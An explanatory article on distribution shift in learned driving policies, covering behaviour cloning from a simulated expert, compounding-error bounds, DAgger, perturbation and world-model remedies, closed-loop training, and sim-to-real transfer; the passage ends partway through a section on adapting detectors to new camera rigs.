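# Distribution shift in learned driving: from one simulated expert to the driving of many people

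## Learning to drive from demonstrations

A driving policy is a function that takes in what a car observes, such as camera images, its own speed and the route ahead, and returns a driving action or a short planned path. Engineers can write this function by hand or train it on examples of driving. The source of the examples is called the expert, whether it is a person, a rule-based program or another trained agent. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a policy learned from and the conditions in which it later works. A very common form in learned driving occurs when a policy learns from a single expert program in a simulator and then has to work with the driving of many people.

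Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street. At each moment the car's sensors deliver an observation o, and the expert takes an action a: it holds back, say, or pulls out and passes. A log of the approach is a list of such pairs. The simplest way to learn from the log is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as ordinary supervised learning. With N recorded pairs and a loss ℓ that measures how far apart two actions are, training adjusts the parameters θ of the policy to minimise

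(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)).

Nothing in this formula refers to safety. The cyclist enters only because the expert acted differently when a cyclist was there.

Researchers can test a learned policy in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they feed the policy recorded frames and compare its planned path with the path the expert took. If the policy plans to drift 20 centimetres towards a cyclist, the test records a 20-centimetre error, but the next frame still shows the street from the expert's position. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, so the next frame shows the cyclist 20 centimetres nearer and the policy has to continue from there. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) combines both modes in one framework, which can either replay the recorded drive or let the simulation depart from it in response to the car's actions. Good open-loop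 prediction does not guarantee good closed-loop driving, so many researchers, including Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) in *LEAD*, do most of their testing in a simulator.

### Where the demonstrations come from

That simulator is CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released as open-source software for training and testing urban driving systems. It provides streets, buildings and vehicles, and lets users choose the sensors and weather. Paying people to drive in a simulator is expensive, so the expert there is usually a program. Nguyen and colleagues start from a rule-based one, PDM-Lite. It searches the map for a route, bends the route around static obstacles, predicts collisions from the exact positions and motions of the other road users, and brakes when it predicts one. PDM-Lite is a privileged expert because it takes those positions and motions directly from the simulator's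 internal state, and no camera could supply them as exactly.

CARLA's public leaderboard grades closed-loop driving with a single number, the driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define it for each route as R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is an infraction factor that starts at 1 and falls with every offence:

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ).

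Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light scores 100/1.4, or about 71. The final score is the average over all routes.

Many published scores follow the older rule in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiplies the penalties together, so each collision with a vehicle reduces P by 40%. Under this rule, a policy can score higher by stopping early. For example, a policy that hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route scores 18 if it stops halfway and 13 if it drives to the end. Under the new rule, it scores 21 if it stops halfway and 26 if it drives to the end. Participants had noticed the problem, and CARLA changed the formula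 in March 2025 and advised against comparing results across the two versions. Nguyen and colleagues' scores use version 2.0. Neither version measures whether a car drives as people do, apart from a penalty for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic.

Data on human driving comes from recordings of real traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore for nuPlan, the largest planning dataset of its kind when it appeared. *NAVSIM* (2024) draws on OpenScene, a lighter redistribution of nuPlan, and keeps mainly the scenes that a car could not handle by holding its speed and heading, about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each,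 574 hours in all, from six American cities. It consists mostly of tracks, which record the position and velocity of every visible vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist ten times a second. The team searched for moments when a cyclist and a vehicle had to respond to each other.

These collections are only loosely "human driving data". The nuPlan drivers were vehicle operators told to drive naturally and safely along known routes, such as those between the hotels and casinos of the Las Vegas Strip, so they are hardly a sample of ordinary drivers. The dataset also leaves out night and heavy rain. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Waymo collection of 4,021 rare and difficult scenes. It mixes manual and autonomous driving, so a policy that copies its recorded paths partly copies Waymo's software. The tracks of surrounding traffic in the Motion Dataset come closer to ordinary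 driving, but they show drivers from outside and don't include what each driver could see.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The training data, from whatever source, form a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

p(o) · π(a|o).

The first factor, p(o), is how often each observation appears in the log. The second, π(a|o), is the probability that the expert takes a given action after that observation. It is a probability because the same driver may sometimes pass a cyclist and sometimes wait behind one. Let p′(o) · π′(a|o) be the corresponding distribution where the policy will be used, with π′ describing the actions that count as right there.

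Covariate shift means that p′(o) differs from p(o) while π′(a|o) equals π(a|o). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to recognise them in cartoons. The images look different, but each animal keeps the same label. Concept shift means that π′(a|o) differs from π(a|o), so the same observation now calls for a different action. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learner, because no method can stay accurate under arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer. The learner needs further information about the change, such as new labelled examples, which even a thousand more hours of the old expert passing cyclists would not provide.

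Replacing the car's cameras changes p(o). A wider lens or a lower mounting alters every image of the cyclist, but the right way to pass stays the same. The distinction is less clean if the new cameras also show less, as in the case of the hidden cyclist below. Replacing the expert changes π(a|o), and CARLA has been used with two experts that differ in this way. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human drove through the simulated town with a wheel and pedals, staying under 60 km/h and trying to avoid collisions but ignoring traffic lights and stop signs. The program that Nguyen and colleagues use as their expert has explicit logic for stopping at lights. At the same red light, the human would drive on and the program would brake, so a policy trained on the human's driving would fail a test based on the program's, even if it perceived the light perfectly.

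The two factors rarely change separately, though. A driver's actions decide which frames come next, so an expert who never stops at lights also produces a log with no frames recorded while stopped at the line. Moving to another city changes both factors. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner on Las Vegas alone, and its open-loop score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 there to 0.28 in Singapore. They point to Singapore's left-hand traffic, which is a clear concept shift. But the same planner scored 0.57 in Boston and 0.41 in Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right, so the side of the road probably accounts for only part of the fall.

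There is also a gap in the definition of concept shift, and it matters for simulators. Comparing π(a|o) with π′(a|o) requires an observation that occurs in both sets of data. A rendered image of a cyclist and a photograph of one never coincide pixel for pixel, and at the photograph the simulated data give π(a|o) no value at all. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift then becomes arbitrary. Their repair starts from optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one distribution of inputs onto the other, which pairs each observation o with nearby observations o′ from the other side. With γ* for this pairing and W₁ for a distance between distributions of actions, the concept shift becomes the average

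E over (o, o′) ~ γ* of W₁(π(·|o), π′(·|o′)).

Chen and Xia's method matches similar scenes and then compares what the two experts do in them. The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. In raw pixels, a rendered cyclist may be closest to a photograph of a lamp post, whereas a comparison of road users' distance and speed will place it close to a real cyclist at the same range. The method accepts either kind of input, but their experiments use enzymes and standard image sets, so their estimates should not be treated as a tested tool for driving.

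### Four differences between one simulated expert and many drivers

A policy trained on PDM-Lite's driving encounters four differences at once when it is exposed to human driving, and removing any three of them would still leave the fourth.

The policy's errors take it to states the expert never visited. If the expert always gave cyclists a wide margin, the log has no frames from half a metre away, and a policy that drifts that close has no example of how to recover. This covariate shift occurs even when the simulator, cameras and expert stay the same. It can also grow, as errors in unfamiliar states lead to further errors (compounding error). *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats this shift as the main difficulty for any policy that learns only from demonstrations.

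Robotics researchers usually sort the differences between simulator and road by the parts of a decision problem, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* as observation, action, transition and reward. In the cyclist example, the simulator has an image without glare or dirt on the lens, brakes that act without delay, a bicycle that never wobbles, and a score that may leave out something people care about, such as how frightening the pass was. Only the observation gap is a plain covariate shift. A delay in the brakes, for example, changes which command is right for the same image.

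The demonstrator changes from one program to many people. Even with real cameras and perfect physics, PDM-Lite would still pass cyclists in only one way, while pooled human logs mix hurried and patient drivers, usually with no label to tell them apart. This is pure concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues considered it serious enough that, when they added CARLA data to human logs, they used only the simulator's perception labels (what is where in the scene) and left out its driving, citing a mismatch in style. They did this as a precaution and did not measure the effect the mismatch would have had.

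The demonstrator's information changes as well. Imagine that a parked van hides the cyclist. PDM-Lite has the cyclist's exact position and slows down; the learner gets an image of a van and a command to slow down. If s is the full state of the scene, the learner's data contain

π(a|o) = Σₛ p(s|o) · π_E(a|s),

where π_E is the expert's rule and p(s|o) is how often each full state lies behind a given image. Let hidden cyclists become rarer and π(a|o) changes, although the expert's rule has not. So a shift that is purely covariate for the expert can turn into a concept shift for the learner. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) takes up the general question behind this, whether covariate shift remains covariate shift once the inputs carry less information.

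### What it can mean to deploy on human data

People who speak of deploying a policy "on aggregated human driving data" may have any of three things in mind.

Driving logs can also be used to test a policy rather than train it. In *NAVSIM*, the policy receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path, which a simple simulation carries out while everyone else moves as recorded, unaffected by the policy. Older tests of this kind measured the distance from the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* criticises that measure because it penalises safe alternatives, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human driver passed. The newer test checks collisions and progress instead, but, as *BLUE* (2026) points out, it still leaves out long interactions and errors that build up over time.

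The logs can also be used for further training. Nguyen and colleagues trained their model for 30 passes on CARLA data and then for another 30 on Waymo's own training set before testing it on Waymo's rare scenes. After this second stage, the pooled drivers in the logs are the expert the model imitates. A good score on held-out logs then shows that the combined training worked, but gives little indication of how a model trained only on the simulated expert's driving would have scored.

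In the third sense, the people in the logs are the traffic. The policy has to share the street with them but does not have to drive like them. A car that passes cyclists exactly as PDM-Lite does may do well in traffic if it anticipates what the driver behind will do. Even a faithful copy of the average driver may fail after one bad drift. Nguyen and colleagues leave real-world closed-loop tests to future work.

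A planner can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. On nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate the logs of human driving, with a simple rule-based planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the car in front.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, traffic replayed from the log | Closed loop, vehicles react |
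|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (imitates human logs) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Rule-based planner | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The planner that better matched the human paths drove worse once its actions affected what happened next. The last column somewhat favours the rule-based planner, because the reacting vehicles follow nearly the same rule as it does, but that planner also leads, though by less, when the traffic replays the log. Neither closed-loop test reproduces driving among people, because only vehicles can react in nuPlan. Pedestrians and cyclists always follow the recording, however closely the car under test passes, since Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

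## Errors that take the car outside its training data

UrbanDriver closely matched human paths but drove worse than a simple rule when its own actions controlled the car. Compounding error is probably part of the reason.

The problem arose with ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the network was trained on about five minutes of a person driving at four miles per hour. It learned to predict the person's steering direction from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. The person kept the van in the middle of the road, so the training data included no views from off-centre and no examples of steering back. The network therefore had no examples of how to recover when it drove by itself and strayed a little.

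Pomerleau generated the missing cases in software. Because he knew where the camera sat relative to the ground, he could compute how the road would look from a slightly different position. From each image the program made 14 more, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees. For each copy, it used a simple geometric model to change the steering direction so that the van would return to the point the person had been heading for. After this training the van drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau reports no run without the extra images, so how much they helped is unknown.

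The shifted and rotated copies covered only errors in the car's position. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When it drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Shifting and rotating the images could not put the ditch on the left, so the copies did not prepare the network for this.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

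Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage such errors can do, and it grows quadratically with the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. A drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a step spent off the road. J(π) is the expected total cost when policy π drives, π* is the expert, and ε is the probability that π chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

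J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The argument is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the expert would have been and has paid the same cost. Let εₜ be the probability of disagreement at step t on the expert's drives. The chance that the first mistake falls at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the training data guarantee nothing about the policy, so every remaining step may cost 1:

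extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts how long its consequences can last.

A policy that acts ten times a second for one minute takes T = 600 steps. If it disagrees with its expert once in 10,000 steps, ε = 0.0001, and the chance of any mistake during the minute is at most 0.06. The bound T²ε, however, is 36 mistaken steps out of 600. This is an average over many drives, most of which are flawless while a few go wrong almost from the start and stay wrong. Over two minutes the bound rises to 144. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the sum above comes to about half of T²ε, and some problems are that bad. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task in which the learner trains on correct previous outputs but must later rely on its own. Their formula for that task gives about 17 mistakes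 for the one-minute drive.

A better bound holds if the policy has a low error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Suppose also that the expert could take over after any single wrong action, at an extra cost of at most u. Now compare drives in which the expert takes over at later and later steps. Each postponement adds one action by the policy, which differs from the expert's with probability ε on average and then costs at most u. After T postponements the policy drives the whole way, so

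J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

With u = 1 and the same ε, the extra cost is 0.06.

The comparison of 36 with 0.06 assumes that the expert can recover from the policy's errors and that the error rate ε is the same in both bounds. If one wrong turn of the wheel on a narrow mountain road leads to a crash even when the expert takes over, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first. The two error rates also refer to different states. A policy that errs once in 10,000 steps on the expert's route may err far more often half a metre to the side, and reducing ε to 0.0001 there takes most of the effort.

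### When the growth disappears, and when it gets worse

The quadratic bound holds the error per step fixed as the drive gets longer. But longer recorded drives contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall. Counting mistakes per drive instead of per step shows this effect.

Suppose the log holds n complete drives by a deterministic expert. The learner has a finite list of M candidate policies that includes the expert's own, and it picks one that matches the expert at every recorded step. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction q of all drives would match all n recorded drives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the chosen policy departs from the expert in no more than ln(M/δ)/n of drives. If a whole drive can cost at most R, the extra cost is at most

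R · ln(M/δ)/n.

The number of steps now matters only through R. If a crash ends the drive and counts once, R is 1 and the length of the drive has no effect. If every step off the road counts, R is T and the cost grows linearly with the number of steps. Plain behaviour cloning achieves this without querying the expert again. However, some candidate policy must reproduce the expert exactly, and no deterministic policy can do that for a pool of drivers who respond differently to the same cyclist.

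Steering breaks the argument in another way. A steering angle is a continuous number, so a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's value. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and all these bounds are useless. If only the size of the difference counts, tiny errors can grow exponentially. Consider a toy car whose offset x from the lane centre shrinks by 10% per step when nobody corrects it:

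xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + aₜ.

The expert makes no correction, so aₜ = 0, and the log contains only offsets of up to 1 centimetre. A policy that has learned a = 0.2x is wrong by at most 2 millimetres in the log. When the policy drives, each offset is 1.1 times the last, so 1 centimetre becomes more than 1 metre in 49 steps, or about five seconds at ten steps a second. This happens even though the car was stable under the expert and the policy imitated the expert almost perfectly on the log. If the log had included an offset of 50 centimetres, the policy would have been wrong by 10 centimetres there, a much larger error to correct in training.

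### DAgger and its need for an expert who answers

Ross and colleagues obtain data from such states with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. That policy drives. In early rounds the expert may take the controls for a random share of the steps, because a poor policy wanders into states that a better one will never visit.
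3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in every state the car visited.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.

During the drives, the policy controls the car and the expert labels the recorded views with the correct actions. If the policy drifts to within half a metre of a cyclist, the next training set includes that view and the action the expert would take to recover. After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy that performs best in validation.

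Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with a cost of at most J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1), where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the states gathered over N rounds. The O(1) term could easily exceed the 0.06 of the example. The proof also assumes unlimited drives per round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a strongly convex loss, which a deep neural network does not have.

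In practice, researchers stop after far fewer rounds. Prakash, Behl and colleagues, in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, ran three rounds in CARLA with dense traffic and many pedestrians, starting from a policy cloned from 10 hours of expert driving. In the town and weather of the training data, the policy completed 46 of 100 test episodes after the first round, 46 after the second and 36 after the third. In new weather, it completed 41, 39 and 38. Prakash and colleagues explain that most of the added data showed ordinary driving, such as going straight in a lane. Rare situations, such as being close to a pedestrian, made up too little of the dataset for the policy to learn from them.

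They therefore kept only the new states in which the policy's braking differed most from the expert's, because most failures came from not braking enough. They also discarded some of the original data to keep the collection at 10 hours. With this change the policy completed 47, 60 and 58 episodes, against 71 for the expert. Selecting states by the policy's uncertainty worked less well, which suggests that this uncertainty was often low where the policy was wrong.

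The fall from 46 to 36 is weaker evidence than the failure to improve, because with 100 episodes per score, chance alone often produces a gap of 7 points. A version of DAgger that started from deliberately disturbed expert driving showed no such fall in a new town and new weather. Its average over five training runs went from 15 to 13 to 18. More rounds did not reliably help, and the choice of states mattered more than their number.

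A more basic objection to DAgger is that it needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches. In a simulator, engineers can usually query an expert program such as PDM-Lite as often as they like, wherever the policy has taken the car. The program will produce a label even if the car is sideways on a pavement, though the label may be poor because its rules may never have had to handle that position. Recorded drivers can't label new states. Each driver left a single path through a scene, and nobody can ask a driver from the Las Vegas logs what they would have done half a metre further left.

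New people could supply the labels. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a car-racing game, and in HG-DAgger, a later variant, a person takes over the car when it gets into trouble. On public roads, this means letting a flawed policy drift towards danger so that someone can correct it. The new person's habits may also differ from those of the drivers in the logs. The remaining remedies get the correction from another source.

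### Perturbed paths in ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) wanted a method that needed no new labels from demonstrators and no reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their planner, developed at Waymo, learned from about 26 million examples from 60 days of real driving. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, with other road users shown as boxes, and its output was a path for the next two seconds. This input made ALVINN's technique much easier to apply, because moving the car only required redrawing the picture.

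Bansal and colleagues took a recorded path and kept its start and end. At the midpoint they moved the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The second half of the curve became an example of how to return to the recorded path. They discarded curves too sharp to drive and gave the rest a tenth of the weight of real examples, so that the network would not learn to weave. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road. They kept those and added penalties for overlapping another object or the roadside, which almost never happens in real logs. In a final variant, called imitation dropout, they switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and related terms.

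They tested five versions in simulation, with 20 scenarios for each situation.

| Training | Recovers from a displaced start | Passes a parked car | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| With perturbed paths | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| With perturbed paths and penalties | 50% | 40% | 95% |
| The same, imitation at half weight | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| The same, imitation dropout | 100% | 90% | 85% |

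Training on the perturbed paths raised the share of cases in which the car recovered from zero to half, with all the recoveries at the lower starting speeds. The penalties helped in the remaining cases only when imitation was given less weight. Each scenario counts for 5 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The recovery test also started the car off-centre and at an angle, much as the training examples did, so it is a poor guide to other kinds of error, such as braking too late.

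Even the imitation-only version guarded against a different feedback error. The network's input showed the car's own recent positions, and in the logs a car that is already slowing down usually goes on to stop. A network can learn to continue that motion and ignore the stop sign. When such a network drives by itself, the car never starts to slow, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to use information about the road. They also ran the final version on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they reported this in videos without counts. They conceded that it could not yet fully compete with conventional planners.

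### Recovery in a learned world model

Hand-made perturbations cover only the errors that engineers think of. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a world model, which is a learned simulator, to produce the unfamiliar states. Another network compresses the camera view and the recent past into a list of 512 numbers, called a latent state, and the world model works on that.

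Training uses recordings of 1.2 seconds. The policy picks a steering and acceleration command from the current latent state, and the world model predicts the state that would follow. The loss compares this prediction with the state computed from the next frame of the expert's drive, and the correction passes back through the world model to the policy's earlier actions. Training randomly continues from the predicted state instead of the recorded one. This puts the policy in states the expert did not visit, where it learns which actions lead back towards states the expert did visit, without anyone having to label the unfamiliar ones. The car doesn't run the world model when it drives.

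In CARLA's Town02, this policy completed 80% of its routes without a crash, against 30% for a behaviour-cloning version with the same driving network. The distance covered differed much less, at 0.9 and 0.8 kilometres. The cloning version also lacked the random sampling of latent states, but Popov and colleagues report that restoring it helped only slightly and that ten times more data did not stop the drift either. They don't say how many routes they used, so the precision of the 50-point gap is hard to judge. They also tested both policies by forcing the steering 30 degrees to one side for 0.3 seconds at a time. The cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the other finished the route.

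The demonstrator in those tests was a trained agent in the simulator, but the method needs only recordings. Popov and colleagues also used it to train a policy on 450 hours of real driving from a fleet of vehicles. They reported that this policy recovered from delayed controls in a more realistic simulator, though the evidence was again only videos. The main doubt is about the world model, which learns from the same demonstrations as the policy. Its predictions are least reliable far from the expert's states, where the policy most needs them to be accurate.

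### Training in closed loop against the logged path

A conventional simulator can compute those consequences from a model of the vehicle's motion. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, let their policy drive through recorded nuPlan scenes during training and reward it for staying near the human driver's path. The policy uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that earn the most reward over the following seconds. At each step the reward is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

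rₜ = 0.7 · exp(−δₜ / 3κₜ) + 0.3 · exp(−|vₜ − vₜ*| / 4).

Here δₜ is the distance between the car and the human driver's position at that moment, κₜ is the distance the driver moved in that step, and vₜ and vₜ* are their speeds in metres per second. A car one step's travel away from the driver still earns 72% of the position term. Dividing by κₜ allows larger deviations at higher speeds, and without it the policy's score fell by almost half.

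This gives much of what DAgger offers without an expert to query. The policy visits the states that its own errors produce, and the recorded path provides feedback at each step on whether it is getting closer or further away. The other vehicles must replay their recorded motion, because the driver's path would stop being a sensible reference if they reacted to the policy. For the same reason, the training run ends with a penalty when the car collides, leaves the road or differs too much in speed from the driver.

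Canevaro and colleagues' test on a small highway simulator comes closest to isolating compounding error, because the demonstrations came from a program driving in that same simulator. With behaviour cloning, 49% of drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 7% for the new method. The team removed the expert program's own failed drives, about a quarter of its total, before training, so not all of the 49% is due to the learner's drift.

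Val14 is a standard set of nuPlan scenes scored out of 100. When the surrounding vehicles reacted to the car, the same small network scored 32 after cloning and 87 after the new training. When those vehicles replayed their logged motion, it scored 54 and 90. Making the network almost 80 times larger, from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters, barely changed the gain over cloning.

However, the 54-point gain overstates the advantage over well-designed imitation. Planners that learn from the logs without driving during training, but use better architectures and perturbed data, already score 77 to 83 in traffic that reacts to the car. When Canevaro and colleagues adapted three such networks to their method, scores rose by 1 to 5 points. On another standard set of scenes, with replayed traffic, DriveMLP scored 86 and the best of those planners scored 90.

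DriveMLP held up better than Diffusion Planner when Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to the steering and acceleration. Under strong noise, in traffic that reacted to the car, DriveMLP still scored above 82, while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40, even though half of its training samples had perturbed states. Canevaro and colleagues argue that fixed perturbations cannot adapt to a policy's own weaknesses. However, the test favours their method, because its reinforcement learning explores by drawing actions at random around the policy's preferred one, which resembles the noise in the test.

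All of these results come from simulations that give the policy the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. The recorded path also limits what the policy can learn. If the car arrives late at a gap in traffic, the reward still favours catching up with the recorded driver, who took the gap, even if waiting is now safer. Self-play, where the policy learns among copies of itself, needs no recorded path, while methods such as SimScale keep the logs and let an algorithm choose the action after a perturbation.

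## Differences between the simulator and the road

A policy that recovers from its own errors in a simulator can still fail on a street, because the simulator only approximates the street. The approximation enters at several points in each step of a drive. Let xₜ be the car's position and motion at step t, and zₜ everything else in the scene, including other road users. Then

oₜ = C(xₜ, zₜ), aₜ = π(oₜ), xₜ₊₁ = V(xₜ, aₜ), zₜ₊₁ = B(zₜ, xₜ).

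The camera C turns the scene into an image, the policy π turns the image into a command, and the vehicle V turns the command into motion. The behaviour B of other road users determines where they go next. When engineers move a policy from a simulator to a car, π stays the same while C, V and B all change. An unfamiliar-looking cyclist (C), brakes that respond late (V) and a cyclist who swerves (B) can all lead to the same collision, but they call for different remedies.

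### What the sensors show

A policy can learn to depend on any regularity in its training images, including one that real roads lack. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues first trained policies in two CARLA towns where all road markings are double lines. On real footage, these policies did not respond to single lines. The team solved the problem by building new simulated maps with single lines, but developers can only make this kind of repair for differences they have noticed.

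Image translation is meant to handle all differences in appearance at once. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) used about 60,000 simulated images, each with the steering angle chosen by a lane-following program, and about 58,000 real images with no steering angles. They trained one network to compress simulated images into a code and another to compress real images into the same kind of code. Two more networks turned a code back into a simulated or a real image. They trained the networks so that an image translated to the other domain and back would match the original, and used a separate network to push translated images to look genuine.

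The steering network received only the code and learned from the simulated labels. If a real left-hand bend and a simulated one have similar codes, steering learned on the simulated bend also works on the real one. Bewley and colleagues also used the steering error to train the translation, so that the code would keep what matters for driving. When they left this out, the error on real images rose by 40 to 50%.

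The car drove 3 km, or twelve lengths of a 250-metre private lane, without the safety driver intervening. The best of four alternatives, a controller trained on translated simulated images, averaged 28 metres per intervention. The other three averaged 9 to 15 metres, less than the 23 metres of a car that only drove straight. Bewley and colleagues stopped each of these comparisons after one length of the lane, so the figures are rough, but the difference from 3 km is too large to be due to chance. However, the task was very easy, because the car travelled at 10 km/h and had the lane to itself.

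The method depends on the translation preserving what is in the scene. The training encourages this but cannot guarantee it, because no real image has a simulated counterpart to check against. On side streets in Cambridge, the car followed its lane when the translation was correct, but the safety driver had to take over when the translation turned another car into footpath.

### Labels and random appearances

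Another approach is to remove most of the visual detail before the image reaches the policy. A segmentation network labels every pixel by what it shows, and the policy works from the labels. Osiński and colleagues used only three labels: road, road marking and everything else. They trained the segmentation network on both simulated and real labelled images, but they trained the policy by reinforcement learning in CARLA, without any real images. Most versions of the policy received the camera image along with the labels. One version that received only the labels drove just slightly worse on real roads, so the labels contained most of the information the policy needed to follow a route.

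They combined this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training. If ξ stands for the settings of the simulator and J_ξ(π) for the reward that the policy earns under them, training looks for the policy that maximises

E over ξ ~ P of J_ξ(π),

where P is the range of settings that the engineers choose. If shadows, brightness and weather change from one drive to the next, the policy earns little by depending on any of them. The real street then only has to look like one more variation. This works if P includes something close to the real street, which engineers cannot check from inside the simulator.

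Osiński and colleagues randomised the weather and rendering quality, and added noise, blur and brightness changes to the images. They tested ten versions of the policy on a full-sized car in more than 400 drives, over nine routes with a total length of about 2.5 km, at 15 to 30 km/h. A version trained with one weather setting, low rendering quality and unaltered images learned faster in the simulator but performed the worst of the ten on the road.

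### A drawing of the scene from above

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, convert the camera image into a drawing of the scene from above, similar to the input of ChauffeurNet. A pre-trained network labels the pixels, and geometry then places the labels on the ground. If the ground is flat and the camera is at height h, a point that appears at an angle θ below the horizon is at distance

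d = h / tan θ.

The camera was 1.7 metres above the road, so a point 10 degrees below the horizon is 9.6 metres away and a point 5 degrees below it is 19 metres away. If the vehicle's nose dips by one degree under braking and the calculation does not correct for it, the nearer point appears about 1 metre too far away and the further one about 5 metres. The drawings are therefore much less reliable at a distance.

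The drawings are rough even for nearby areas. Huang and colleagues compared them with exact drawings from the simulator on 200 simulated frames. For each category, they measured overlap as the area labeled with that category in both drawings divided by the area labeled with it in either. The overlap was 0.35 for road surface and below 0.01 for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. A policy trained on exact drawings can accept the rough ones as input because the format is the same, but it may not be able to drive with them.

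Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy in two phases, with a million steps on exact drawings and then half a million on rough ones computed from simulated camera images. The second phase made the simulated input about as poor as the real input. In CARLA, the original policy completed 57% of its test routes with exact drawings and the simulator's own controls, while the final policy completed 27% with rough drawings and new controls. The original policy completed 20% with rough drawings and no retraining, so the retraining gained about two routes in thirty, which could be chance. Of the final policy's 30 drives, 13 ended with the car running a red light, probably because traffic lights hardly appear in the rough drawings.

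### A new camera rig for an old detector

The same geometry causes trouble when a model trained on real images is used on another real car. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly released detectors, which locate vehicles in three dimensions from several cameras, on cars with different cameras. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding vehicles without raising false alarms. One detector scored only 0.041 on a car with five cameras, although it had the correct positions and angles of the new cameras.

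Zhu and colleagues' method, Released-to-Real, first re-renders the new cameras' images as the old cameras would have taken them. The detector may still contain assumptions about the old car, and the method corrects these without changing any of the network's weights.

The spatial correction deals with the height of the camera. On flat ground, a point at distance d appears

r = f · h / d

pixel rows below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. During training, a detector can learn that a certain row means a certain distance, which is true only for the old height h. If the new camera is 40% higher, the same patch of road appears 40% further below the horizon, and the learned distance is wrong.

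To find this assumption, Zhu and colleagues fed the network images without any content and averaged the features it produced. Since there was nothing to detect, whatever remained reflected the layout of the old cameras. They call this component P_s and found that it varied by image row. They then stretched its rows below the horizon to fit the new camera, which gave a new component P_t, and replaced the old one in the features F of every real image:

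F_new = F − P_s + P_t.

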